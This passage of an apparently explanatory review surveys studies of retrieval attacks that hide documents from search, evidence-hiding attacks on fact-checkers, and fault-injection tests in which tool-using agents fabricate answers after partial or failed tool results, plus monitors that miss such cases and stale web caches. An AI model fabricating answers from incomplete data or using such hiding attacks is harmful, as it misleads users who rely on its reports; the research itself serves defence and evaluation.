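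The researchers measured recall, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top results. They used four sets of difficult questions, on economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The table gives average recall in the top 50 results.

| Retriever | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 37.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% |
| Jina Embeddings v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% |
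| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% |
| Granite Embedding R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% |

The same added words affected several retrievers, although the attacker had prepared them on a different model. But even on the most vulnerable retriever, recall fell by only about 15% of its original value, so an attacker trying to push one particular document out of the top 50 would usually fail. A smaller fall in rank could be enough to exclude a document from a system that keeps only five, but the published figures cover only the top 25 and top 50, where the pattern is similar.

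The test also gave the attacker an advantage, because the researchers altered every relevant document, an average of about four to eight per question. Someone who could edit only one page would leave the others available. In the pharmacist's case, there may be only one recall notice, but it is on a regulator's website that the public cannot edit.

A reranker can't restore a document that the first search has dropped. In tests of two retriever-reranker pairs, ranking quality fell in 23 of 24 comparisons, mostly by small amounts.

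Li, Cao and colleagues write that they know of no existing defence that applies to their attack. Defences against poisoned collections usually inspect the documents that a search returns, but this attack keeps the affected document out of the results. This is a strong argument against relying on those defences, but the paper's results suggest other possible ones. One retriever was almost unaffected, and the researchers suspect this is because its developers had trained it to withstand added text. Every altered document also had higher perplexity than its original. The increase was hard to spot only against the whole collection, where many genuine documents scored higher, so a website that keeps its edit history could compare the two versions directly. In the example the researchers print, a biology article ends with a string of unrelated programming terms, which a human editor would probably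 notice.

The paper suggests, but does not show, that ordinary edits could hide documents in the same way, which would mean this can happen by accident as well as through an attack. It examines only the search results and does not test a model's answers using the remaining documents, so it does not show that any answer was lost or changed.

### The untested case: deleting the evidence

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022), an earlier study of automated fact-checkers, comes closer to measuring what happens when evidence disappears. These systems search for evidence about a claim and label it supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked systems that check claims against Wikipedia. In some attacks, they rewrote or disguised the relevant sentences so that the system failed to find or interpret them. In others, they planted new sentences that supported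 a false claim.

Hiding evidence reduced the system's accuracy on true claims from 89% to between 26% and 69%, depending on the method. Of the verdicts that changed, 69% to 90% became "not enough information". When the researchers planted false evidence instead, at most 11% of the changed verdicts became "not enough information", and most of the rest became definite but wrong.

The attacks also required different access. Hiding evidence worked only if the attacker could replace the original sentences, while planted sentences worked even when the genuine evidence was still available. Adding a single sentence reduced accuracy on false claims from 71% to 44%. This may help explain why later researchers have concentrated on added text, which requires less of the attacker and gives more control over the result.

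Abdelnabi and Fritz excluded deletion, the simplest way to hide evidence, because they thought it might look suspicious and is not always possible. They described their subtler edits as a "smarter delete". Yet they also cite cases of people removing incriminating information and political scandals from Wikipedia. Later work has also left deletion untested. Shafran and colleagues and Li, Wang and colleagues both assume an attacker who cannot remove or alter other people's documents, and Zhang and colleagues designed their test so that no legitimate document went missing.

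The fact-checking results do not show how chatbots would respond to missing evidence. The fact-checking systems had a label for insufficient evidence, and their developers had trained them on tens of thousands of examples of when to use it. A chatbot has no such fixed option and may answer from the sources that remain. If the recall notice vanished from the pharmacist's collection, we could not tell from these experiments whether the agent would say that it did not know or report that the tablets were safe.

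## What do agents do when a tool fails or returns only part of the data?

When a tool returns a clear error message, agents usually try again, look for the data elsewhere or tell the user they could not get it. But when a tool returns only part of the data, with no sign that the rest is missing, they often treat the data as complete and state a wrong answer as fact.

The evidence comes from fault injection experiments, in which researchers make a tool fail and record what the agent does next. The researchers chose faults that resemble ordinary breakdowns, and none of the experiments included an attacker.

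### One environment, nine faults

Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic, in which an agent has eight tools for working with files, databases, a small web server and a command line. The files and databases are real, so some of the errors are too. For example, if the researchers lock a file, the operating system returns the error. The agent gets 30 tasks, each of which needs a minimum of between two and seven tool calls. Every task has a known correct answer and a second way to reach it if the first fails.

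A fault occurs the first time the agent makes a particular call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. The other six faults persist however often the agent retries, so it has to find another route to get past them. These faults are a denied permission, a required login, a missing item, malformed output, a script that ends in an error, and a partial result.

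The researchers tested agents built on four models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each task three times with each fault that could apply to it, which made 2,100 runs with faults. Another model compared each final answer with the correct one and classed it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. An honest failure meant that the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

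| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |

How often an agent is right does not necessarily indicate how safely it fails. Haiku gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek, but about half of its failures were fabrications, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's.

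Fabrication depended more on the kind of fault than on the choice of model, but together the two explained only about a tenth of the variation.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
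| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial results led to fabrication more than twice as often as any other fault, and they were the worst fault for every agent. Even DeepSeek fabricated an answer in 27.2% of runs with partial results. When permission was denied, agents rarely recovered, but they failed honestly in 78.1% of runs.

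The recovery rate after a denied permission was low partly because the test barred agents from unlocking files themselves. When the researchers lifted that rule, DeepSeek's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Unlocking the file was a legitimate repair in this test, but on a company's network someone may have locked it on purpose.

The 38.3% figure for partial results probably understates the problem, because the agent received normal data in 101 of the 324 runs. In those runs, either the agent never made the relevant call or the result contained nothing to degrade, such as a table with a single row. However, in web responses the fault changed numbers instead of removing records, so some of the runs tested wrong data rather than missing data. The paper also gives no fabrication rate for runs without a fault, so it is hard to tell how many of these wrong answers the agents would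 have given anyway.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that retried less fabricated answers more often. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. This does not prove that retrying prevents fabrication, because a partial result never fails visibly, so runs with partial results automatically fall into the group with few retries.

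The researchers therefore looked separately at partial and malformed results. In 91% of the runs with one of these faults, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The researchers call it silent ingestion when an agent immediately accepts degraded data as valid and bases its answer on it without retrying or mentioning a problem. The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 had correctly added up the half of the rows it received. The pharmacist's agent could make the same mistake with the 20 of 63 recall notices it received.

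To test whether the content of the response was responsible, the researchers ran a payload-swap experiment. They changed what the tool returned but kept the tasks, the failing call and the duration of the fault the same.

| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading partial result | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
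| A message that the data was unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Agents fabricated more than twice as often after a partial result as after a denial. The share of honest failures hardly changed, so clear denials mainly led to more correct answers. Each task had a second route to the answer, and a denial probably gave agents a reason to look for it that a plausible partial result did not. A source that was completely offline would therefore mislead these agents less often than one that returned half its records.

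The effect was larger for DeepSeek than for the smaller Llama model. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while Llama fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* seems to contradict this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies to only 3.5% of truncated results in its benchmark, the lowest rate for any failure that the tool did not announce. A reply counted as dishonest if it contained a fabrication or gave a false reason for the missing answer. But each question asked for a single value, such as an account balance, and the truncation removed that value, so the model could detect that the answer was missing. An agent with half the rows of a sales table can still calculate a total. Truncation is probably most misleading when enough data remains to produce an answer, although no experiment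 has varied this directly.

### Software that cuts results by design

Agents can receive partial results without a fault or an attacker, because the software that connects a model to its tools often shortens long results to save space in the context. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines a system that kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. This kind of cut removes whatever comes last, however important it is to the question. In 720 evaluation runs, the system cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut left the data in a broken format. Across 742 calls with shortened results, the model received one field 4.7% of the time and another 99.3%.

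Some software marks where it has removed text. *TurnCost* (2026) counts these markers in 600 runs by coding agents. They appeared in fewer than 1% of tool results, but 367 of the runs contained at least one. A marker shows the model that text is missing, and the paper recommends that software also give the agent a way to retrieve it.

### What reduced fabrication, and where it stopped working

The agents in RetryRealistic normally write out their reasoning before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when results were partial. Writing out the reasoning gives an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

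The researchers also added an honesty prompt, a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. This cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. Most of the improvement came in cases where the error was visible, such as a denied permission, where fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. With partial results it went from 38% to 40%, because agents can't report missing data they haven't noticed.

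Their most elaborate remedy was a monitor, a second model that supervised the agent. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each further step and could send the agent a correction. Before the agent delivered its final answer, the system also made up to four checks:

- Program code looked for the answer's main values in the data that the tools had returned.
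- If the answer contained no value to check, the system asked the agent to restate it.
- For totals, averages and counts, code repeated the calculation using the retrieved rows.
- The monitor judged whether the answer still addressed the original question.

If an answer failed a check, the agent had one chance to revise it. The researchers used code for the checks because an earlier version, which asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones.

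The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. For partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial results, because it started only after an error and a partial result does not produce one. The final checks could also miss partial data. If code adds up the same half of the sales table, it also gets $32,000 and confirms the wrong answer. To catch the mistake, the system would need the expected number of rows from another source.

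The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps. With the monitor, Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested a much simpler remedy, telling the model to begin each reply with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Two other instructions told the model to check the data but gave it no set way to declare a failure, and they helped much less. Every tool call in this benchmark failed, so the result does not show how often the extra line would make a model reject good data. The benchmark also contained few cases like the sales table, where the remaining data is enough to calculate a believable answer.

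### Noticing a wrong value

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents detected 91.3% of explicit errors but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of their apparent detections may have been luck.

The study tested six models from three families on 24 tasks in simulated services, such as travel booking and share trading. Each fault occurred once, and the tools then worked normally. For the hidden fault, the tool returned a believable but altered result: a number off by 20% to 60%, a list missing one item, or a field with different content. Only the missing list item resembles withheld information, so the 58.8% figure mainly concerns altered data.

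A model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had noticed a problem. Its judgements matched a human's in 86% of the trials that both assessed. An agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it counted as having missed it.

Asking agents to check every result did not help two Claude models detect hidden faults. Their detection rate was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The honesty prompt also failed with partial results. Both findings suggest that a general reminder is a weak defence against data that looks normal.

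The study also measured whether agents recovered, by comparing the state of the simulated service at the end of each trial with its state after a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. The match rate was 59.6% after a timeout and 60.4% after a wrong value, both within normal variation. Only the loss of a whole tool clearly reduced it, to 39.9%. But this measure doesn't cover what the agent told the user. Answering the pharmacist's question changes nothing in any database, so even a dangerously wrong answer would count as a full recovery.

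### Faults that affect every tool

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) analysed 57,240 public discussions about software that uses the Model Context Protocol to find out which faults occur in practice. The resulting mix of faults was 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed results, and 10% delays or missing responses. Silent faults may be more common than this suggests, because people tend to report problems they can see and reproduce.

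The researchers then placed a program between agents and their tools to reproduce these faults. They tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three kinds of agent software. Another model rated how well each agent completed its task, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

Much of that drop reflects how severe the faults were. About 91% of the faults were permanent, and each of these affected every later call to any tool. In many runs the agent had no way to get the data, so no agent could have finished the task.

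The score does not distinguish honest failure from fabrication either. One agent told the user that it could not search a map service, offered to try another approach, and received zero. Another worked out unit conversions from memory without calling a tool and received 9.8 for fulfilling the task. That also happened in some fault-free runs, but it shows that a plausible answer can earn a high score without any evidence.

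In the reasoning the researchers examined, agents did not distinguish between permanent and temporary faults. They typically treated a fault as a formatting mistake of their own and tried a slightly different call or a similar tool. The experiment included no truncated or partial results. The researchers point out that a skilled attacker could do more damage than the randomly chosen faults did.

### How the error reaches the model

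The same error can lead to different behaviour depending on where it appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) on 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used three kinds of error: temporary ones, which call for a retry; ones the model could fix by changing its request; and ones it could not fix, where it should stop and tell the user.

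Agent software normally puts an error in the tool's reply. After a temporary error delivered this way, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. The researchers then deleted the failed call and its reply from the conversation, described the error in a note attached to the user's request, and added a sentence of advice. With these changes, all six models repeated the call every time. Because the advice told them what to do, this result doesn't show that they had worked out the right response themselves.

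Deleting the record of the failed call made one model family less likely to stop after errors it could not fix. Llama 3.3 70B normally stopped after 95% of these errors. Without the record it stopped after only 2%, even though the note described the error and included an instruction to stop. When the researchers kept the record and placed the note after it, the model stopped every time.

This second version was built into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark for tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The software had to recognise each error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of the visible errors in ToolMaze.

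A small test shows that a coding agent can invent data even when a tool clearly fails. The agent had to fetch data from a service and save the results in a file, but the service refused every request. Without the new software, agents using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B saved a results file in 33% and 50% of runs. Because no data had arrived, the contents must have been invented. With the software, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs and never created a file. These percentages are rough because each model had only six tasks.

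Advice can also make an agent give up too soon. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents that managed files and reported issues on GitLab, a platform for software projects. An agent that tried to finish too early received either a neutral reminder that it could take another turn or a list of unfinished steps, with advice to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini completed 65.7% of tasks with the neutral reminder and 57.4% with the advice. In 20 matched pairs of runs, only the agent with the neutral reminder succeeded, and in all 20 the obstacle was a temporary limit on requests. The advised agents truthfully reported that they had not finished, but they could have finished by trying again.

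Woo and colleagues also identify a security risk in their method. The method moves text from a tool into the user's part of the conversation, where models give it more authority. An attacker who controlled the error message could therefore use it to give the model instructions. Woo and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Why the studies differ on timeouts and model size

The studies give very different pictures of timeouts, partly because the word describes different events.

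| Study | What happened after the timeout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Each retry had a 50% chance of success, and another route existed | 60.0% correct, 14.7% fabricated |
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | Later calls worked normally | Agents noticed 91.6%; recovery was within normal variation |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | Every later call failed too, and no other source existed | No dishonest replies with the standard instructions |

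The 14.7% and the zero are the hardest figures to reconcile. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the model needed one fictional value that it could not have known, so it would have had to invent an answer. The tasks in RetryRealistic took several steps, which gave the agent more chances to make mistakes while working around the timeout, including mistakes unrelated to the timeout. The studies also used different models.

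The faults that Iannillo and colleagues tested included tool calls that never returned. The larger of their two models failed to finish 20 of its 225 runs with faults, and 18 of those reached the overall 50-minute limit. The user would have received no answer in those runs, which is a loss of availability but not a misleading reply.

None of these experiments was designed to test the pharmacist's situation, in which the best source times out and an inadequate substitute is available. An agent that reads last year's label after a timeout has a real document to cite, so the low fabrication rates for timeouts may not apply.

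The studies also differ on whether larger models cope better. Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that gpt-oss-120B kept a larger share of its normal score than gpt-oss-20B, although their data could not rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The larger model also finished slightly fewer of the runs with faults (91.1% compared with 95.6%). In RetryRealistic, by contrast, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave more correct answers than the 8-billion one and fabricated less. The design of the faults may explain the difference, because a more capable model can use a second route to the data but gains little when every tool is broken.

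Results on reasoning are also mixed. Removing written reasoning increased fabrication in RetryRealistic. Yet in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, models that reason at length before acting reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often than related models that do not. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. Because the study counted only problems that an agent mentioned, a reasoning model that worked around a fault without mentioning it would have appeared not to notice it. The first study also compared versions of the same agent, while the second compared different models.

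### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these experiments were well behind the best available by late 2026. Gupta also tested two much newer ones, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which were far more reliable than GPT-4o mini when the task was still possible. Each model had 96 planned runs with each version of the recovery software, and in 84 of those 96 the agent could overcome the fault. Even without advice, Opus completed all 84 and Sol completed 83, with the outcome of the last one unknown. GPT-4o mini completed 67.

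In a separate experiment, however, Sol completed fewer tasks with advice than with the neutral reminder when several server errors occurred in a row. This lowered its overall success rate by 7.9 percentage points.

The GitLab tasks were also simple in that the instructions supplied the exact text to write, so the agent never had to draw a conclusion from the data it retrieved. Most of the faults were visible errors. In some others, a change went through but its confirmation was lost. The near-perfect scores therefore do not show whether either model would notice that half the rows of a sales table were missing.

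## When do AI systems answer from old copies, and do they notice?

Old data can be even harder to notice than missing data, because an old copy may be complete, genuine and correctly formatted. Measurements from autumn 2026 show that major AI services often answer from stored copies of web pages, some hours or days old, without telling the user. Models do well when they see dated versions of a fact side by side, but much worse when they have to decide whether something they read earlier needs checking again. Apart from a small test of age labels in a study of an attack, all of this evidence comes from ordinary operation or from tests without an attacker.

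### Caches, expiry times and remembered failures

A cache makes repeated requests faster and cheaper by reusing earlier responses. A browser's cache serves one person, while a shared cache serves many. Because the original can change, a copy usually has an expiry time. After that, the cache should fetch the page again or ask the website whether it has changed. Websites set these rules in Cache-Control, a line of instructions that travels with each page. Its common settings include:

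- **max-age=60:** the cache may reuse the copy for 60 seconds.
- **no-cache:** the cache may keep the copy but must check with the website before each reuse.
- **private:** a cache that serves several users must not keep the page.
- **no-store:** no cache should keep the page at all.

A cache can also store errors, which engineers call negative caching. If a page returns an error, the cache repeats that error for a while instead of requesting the page again. This reduces requests to a website that is already having trouble, but users may be told that a page is broken after its owner has fixed it.

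### Telling a stored copy from a fresh one

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how AI services handle web pages between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They tested the APIs (the interfaces that developers' programs use) of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, as well as ten consumer apps. For the main tests, they ran two websites of their own. One used Cloudflare, a company that delivers pages for many websites, and the other answered requests directly. The main findings held on both sites, so Cloudflare did not cause them.

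Each test page had a new address and contained unguessable codes, so a model could quote a code only if it had received the page's text. The researchers first asked a service about a page, which made the service fetch it. After a delay, they asked for a different code on the same page, one that the service could not copy from its first answer. If the service gave the right code and the website's log showed no new request, the service had used a stored copy. In other tests, the researchers changed the page between the two questions and used the code in the answer to tell which version the model had read.

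They also tested pages they did not control: 90 homepages that change often, and eight public counters whose values only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. A counter shows how old an answer is, since a service that reports the value from two hours ago is using two-hour-old information.

### Shared copies and ignored rules

In every completed trial, the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs answered one customer's question from a page fetched for another. The tests used smaller or mid-range models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5. But each company also reused copies across its different models, so a stronger model would probably receive the same old page.

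Google's API fetched the page again every time, although technical problems limited the researchers to a short check. Google's documentation says its tool uses a stored copy if the page is already in its index, but the test pages were new. Among eight apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat always shared copies between separate accounts, and Grok did so in two of three runs. Gemini reused a copy only within the same account, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again each time. In a test of personalised links, no account received a page meant for another, so sharing did not expose private content.

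Websites' cache rules had little effect on whether the APIs reused old copies. Chen and colleagues published the same kind of page with 19 different settings and asked about each one again over up to 80 minutes. OpenAI reused every page for about 30 minutes, whatever the setting, and xAI never fetched any of them again. Anthropic also ignored the settings at first. From 17 October it fetched no-store pages afresh for every question, but it still reused pages marked private or no-cache. None of the three APIs ever sent a website a request to check whether a page had changed.

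### How long an update takes to reach an answer

The table combines tests on the researchers' own pages with tests on public counters. The lags are typical values for most of the eight counters.

| Service | When answers began to reflect a changed page | Lag on public counters | What happened after a broken page was working again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Not tested | Almost none | Not tested |
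| OpenAI | After about 30 minutes | About 1 hour | No new request for about 25 minutes; later answers often still reported the error |
| xAI | After a day or more | About 8 hours | Quick recovery from two kinds of error, none from "page not found" |
| Anthropic | After a day or more | About 11 hours | No new request during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours |

OpenAI's 30 minutes is a best case, because about 60% of its answers still quoted the old version of a page after its service had fetched the new one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the service answers from the copy it already holds and uses the new fetch to update that copy for the next question, but they could not confirm this from outside. If they are right, a website owner who sees the request in the log may wrongly assume that the user received the current page.

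Some copies were much older than the typical lag. One of the counters was a public stream of random numbers from NIST, which marks the page no-store. Anthropic mostly answered from a copy of it that was more than ten days old, even though by then it was fetching the researchers' own no-store pages afresh. Google was usually current, but when a fetch failed it sometimes gave a value more than a day old without a warning. Every fetch of an earthquake feed failed, and the model gave timestamps that the feed had never contained. These matched the time of the question except that the year was two to four years too early, which looks more like fabrication than an old copy.

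On the 90 homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. The regulator in the pharmacist's case announced the recall on 2 June. A pharmacist who asked on 10 June would miss it only if the copy were more than eight days old, but one who asked on the evening of 2 June could miss it if the copy were from that morning.

The homepage figures cover only Anthropic because its API reports when it fetched each page. For the other services, the researchers could not reliably tell an outdated answer from one that was wrong for another reason. Anthropic's stale copies are therefore better documented partly because the company discloses more. Developers can see the retrieval time and, with a recent version of the tool, request a fresh copy, but app users see neither the time nor that option.

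### Failures that outlast the fault

To test negative caching, the researchers made a new page return an error during the first question, then repaired the page and asked again. Anthropic's service never requested the repaired page during the test, and its answers kept describing the page as broken. xAI's service recovered quickly from "service unavailable" and "access forbidden" errors, but never tried again after a "page not found" error. OpenAI's service fetched the page again after about 25 minutes, but 70% of its later answers still quoted the original error.

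Users can see these failures because the service tells them it could not read the page. But the message is out of date, and a user who believes it has no reason to try the page directly. In the pharmacist's case, a fault of a few minutes on the regulator's website could keep the recall notice out of answers for hours.

### Text that the service downloads but the model never sees

A service can also fetch the current page but pass only part of it to the model. xAI downloaded whole pages but used only about the first half megabyte. On pages of one and two megabytes, its answers left out every code beyond that point without mentioning that anything was missing. If the notice for the pharmacist's batch came near the end of a very long list, the model would receive a partial list that looked complete.

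None of the three services in this test read text that a page adds by running JavaScript, the programming language many sites use to load their main content. They also skipped data stored inside script blocks, even when it was plain text. About 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked contain data in one such format, but the researchers did not measure how often skipping this data affects answers.

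OpenAI read a file labelled as plain text but rejected the identical file labelled as Markdown, a simple format that many developers recommend for language models. It also rejected XML, CSV and Word files. In these cases the answer did include a notice that the format was unsupported, so the user could look elsewhere.

A citation does not prove that the service read the page. In the homepage test, xAI cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46% in which it said it could not read the page.

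### What outsiders could not see

Chen and colleagues could see the requests that reached their websites and the answers that came back, but not what happened in between. They do not know what text the services store, or why Anthropic treated two no-store pages differently. They also could not measure how often real users receive old copies, since that depends on how many people ask about the same pages. Their two websites were new, and services may handle established ones differently. Anthropic's change in October also shows that such findings can quickly go out of date.

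The study measured ordinary service behaviour, not attacks, and the researchers do not describe their findings as security vulnerabilities. It shows that old copies and remembered failures are common enough to matter, but not that an attacker could choose which page becomes outdated, or when.

### Several versions of one fact in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between conversations, and those notes go out of date too. Suppose an agent notes which team a cyclist rides for, then adds a second note when the cyclist changes teams. If a user asks for the cyclist's current team, both notes match the question about equally well, so a search by similarity does not show which one is up to date.

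In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested search methods on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's employers and teams' coaches, and reported results for 468 of them. A plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 92.5%.

However, ranking a current fact first did not guarantee a correct answer. Murshed compared two ways of managing memory that returned the same first result for every question, and that result was current 98.9% of the time. One replaced old versions as new ones arrived. The other, which Murshed built only as a comparison, kept them all, so outdated versions also appeared among the five notes the model received. Two open models answered from these notes, with and without each note's year.

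| Memory | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, no dates | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old versions replaced | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Old versions kept | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Without dates, the two memories differed by 65.6 percentage points with Qwen and 29.5 points with GLM. Because the top result was always the same, the other four notes must have caused the difference. A developer who checks only whether the top result is current would rate the two memories as equally good.

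The models could not reliably identify which of two contradictory notes was newer, and the order of the notes influenced their choice. With Qwen, sorting by date made answers 22.9 points less accurate than a plain search. When Murshed reversed the order of the retrieved notes, the same method was 13.9 points more accurate than a plain search. Showing the year removed most of the problem, because the model could then resolve the contradiction itself.

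Murshed also tested four published memory systems on 150 facts, with Qwen answering the questions. Graphiti correctly marked most outdated facts as no longer valid, but its standard search still returned them, and 59.3% of the answers were correct. Ranking the valid facts first raised this to 89.3%. An older release of Mem0, which replaced outdated memories, gave 72.0% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for a newer release that only added new ones. When later notes used shortened names, the newer release was more accurate.

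Deleting old facts can also remove accurate ones. ERASE, which Murshed rebuilt from its published description, uses a model to keep, rewrite or delete stored facts whenever new information arrives. With GLM making those decisions, 98.0% of the answers were correct. With Qwen, the system sometimes deleted accurate facts about unrelated subjects, and for 13.3% of the facts no version appeared in the results. Murshed describes these system tests as the narrowest evidence in the paper.

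### Company data and refresh schedules

Companies often copy data from several systems into one store that an agent can search quickly. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, found that whether the answers get worse as the store gets older depends on whether the system keeps refreshing its copies.

They simulated a company that manages software licences and recorded every change in a log, so they could work out the correct answer for any date. This allowed them to separate outdated answers from other mistakes. If g(t) is the correct answer at time t, an answer a counts as a freshness error when

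a ≠ g(T) and a = g(T_eff)

T is the time of the question, and T_eff is when the system last refreshed the data it used. A stale answer is wrong at T but was right at T_eff. An answer that was wrong at both times points to a different problem, such as faulty reasoning.

The researchers asked 180 questions in each run. With scheduled refreshes, there were seven freshness errors when the store was one day old, four at 14 days and four at 28 days. Without refreshes, there were also seven errors after one day, but 45 after 28 days. Turning off the refreshes lowered the share of correct answers at 28 days from 65.0% to 36.7%.

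| Type of data | Refresh interval | Age at day 28 with refreshes | Freshness errors with refreshes | Freshness errors without refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| User status | 1 day | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Prices | 7 days | 5 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 29 days | 0 | 0 |

The contract terms were the oldest data in the refreshed store, yet they caused no errors at 28 days because they rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. If a regulator publishes one recall a day and a pharmacy's system copies the database once a week, the copy can be missing about seven notices just before the next refresh, compared with about one if the system copied it daily. A company should therefore base each interval on how often the data changes.

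The runs without refreshes also indicate what can happen when a fault stops updates or someone blocks them, as in a freeze attack on software updates. A company might not notice from its usual measurements. The test system's count of expired data was zero both with and without refreshes, because it renewed everything before expiry when refreshes were on and skipped the expiry check when they were off. Singh and colleagues recommend recording when each type of data was last refreshed.

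The study used one model and simulated data, so it cannot show how common these errors are in real companies. The 14-day run also used a different model setting. The rise from four errors to 45 is too large to be chance, though the difference between seven and four means little.

### Deciding when to check again

A fresh source helps only if the agent checks it. Suppose the pharmacist returns to the same conversation after lunch and asks about the batch again. The morning's search result is still in the context, so the agent can either rely on it or repeat the search.

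Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, compared such decisions with people's preferences. They created 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from archives that hardly change to share prices that change within seconds. Each conversation came in three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and calculated a score for each model:

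score = ½ × (share of "check again" cases in which the model called a tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)

A model scores 50% if it always checks again, never checks, or guesses at random. Without timestamps, the models had no direct way to know how much time had passed, and the best of 18 scored just above 55%. Even when every message carried its date and time, no model scored more than 65%.

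Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, even when people thought it was unnecessary. They also made more calls in longer conversations, as if the number of messages measured time. Qwen3 models had the timestamps but mentioned them in fewer than 4% of the written reasoning texts examined.

A brief reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training small open models on some of the scenarios greatly improved their scores on the rest, so the weakness seems correctable.

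All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better. The score also measures agreement with people, not whether the information had changed. An agent that checks more often than people think necessary wastes time but is less likely to miss a recall.

### What date labels fix and what they leave

In Murshed's tests, date labels worked well because the current version was nearly always among the notes, so the model only had to choose the later date. Labels are less effective when the context contains a single old result and the model has to judge whether it is too old to use.

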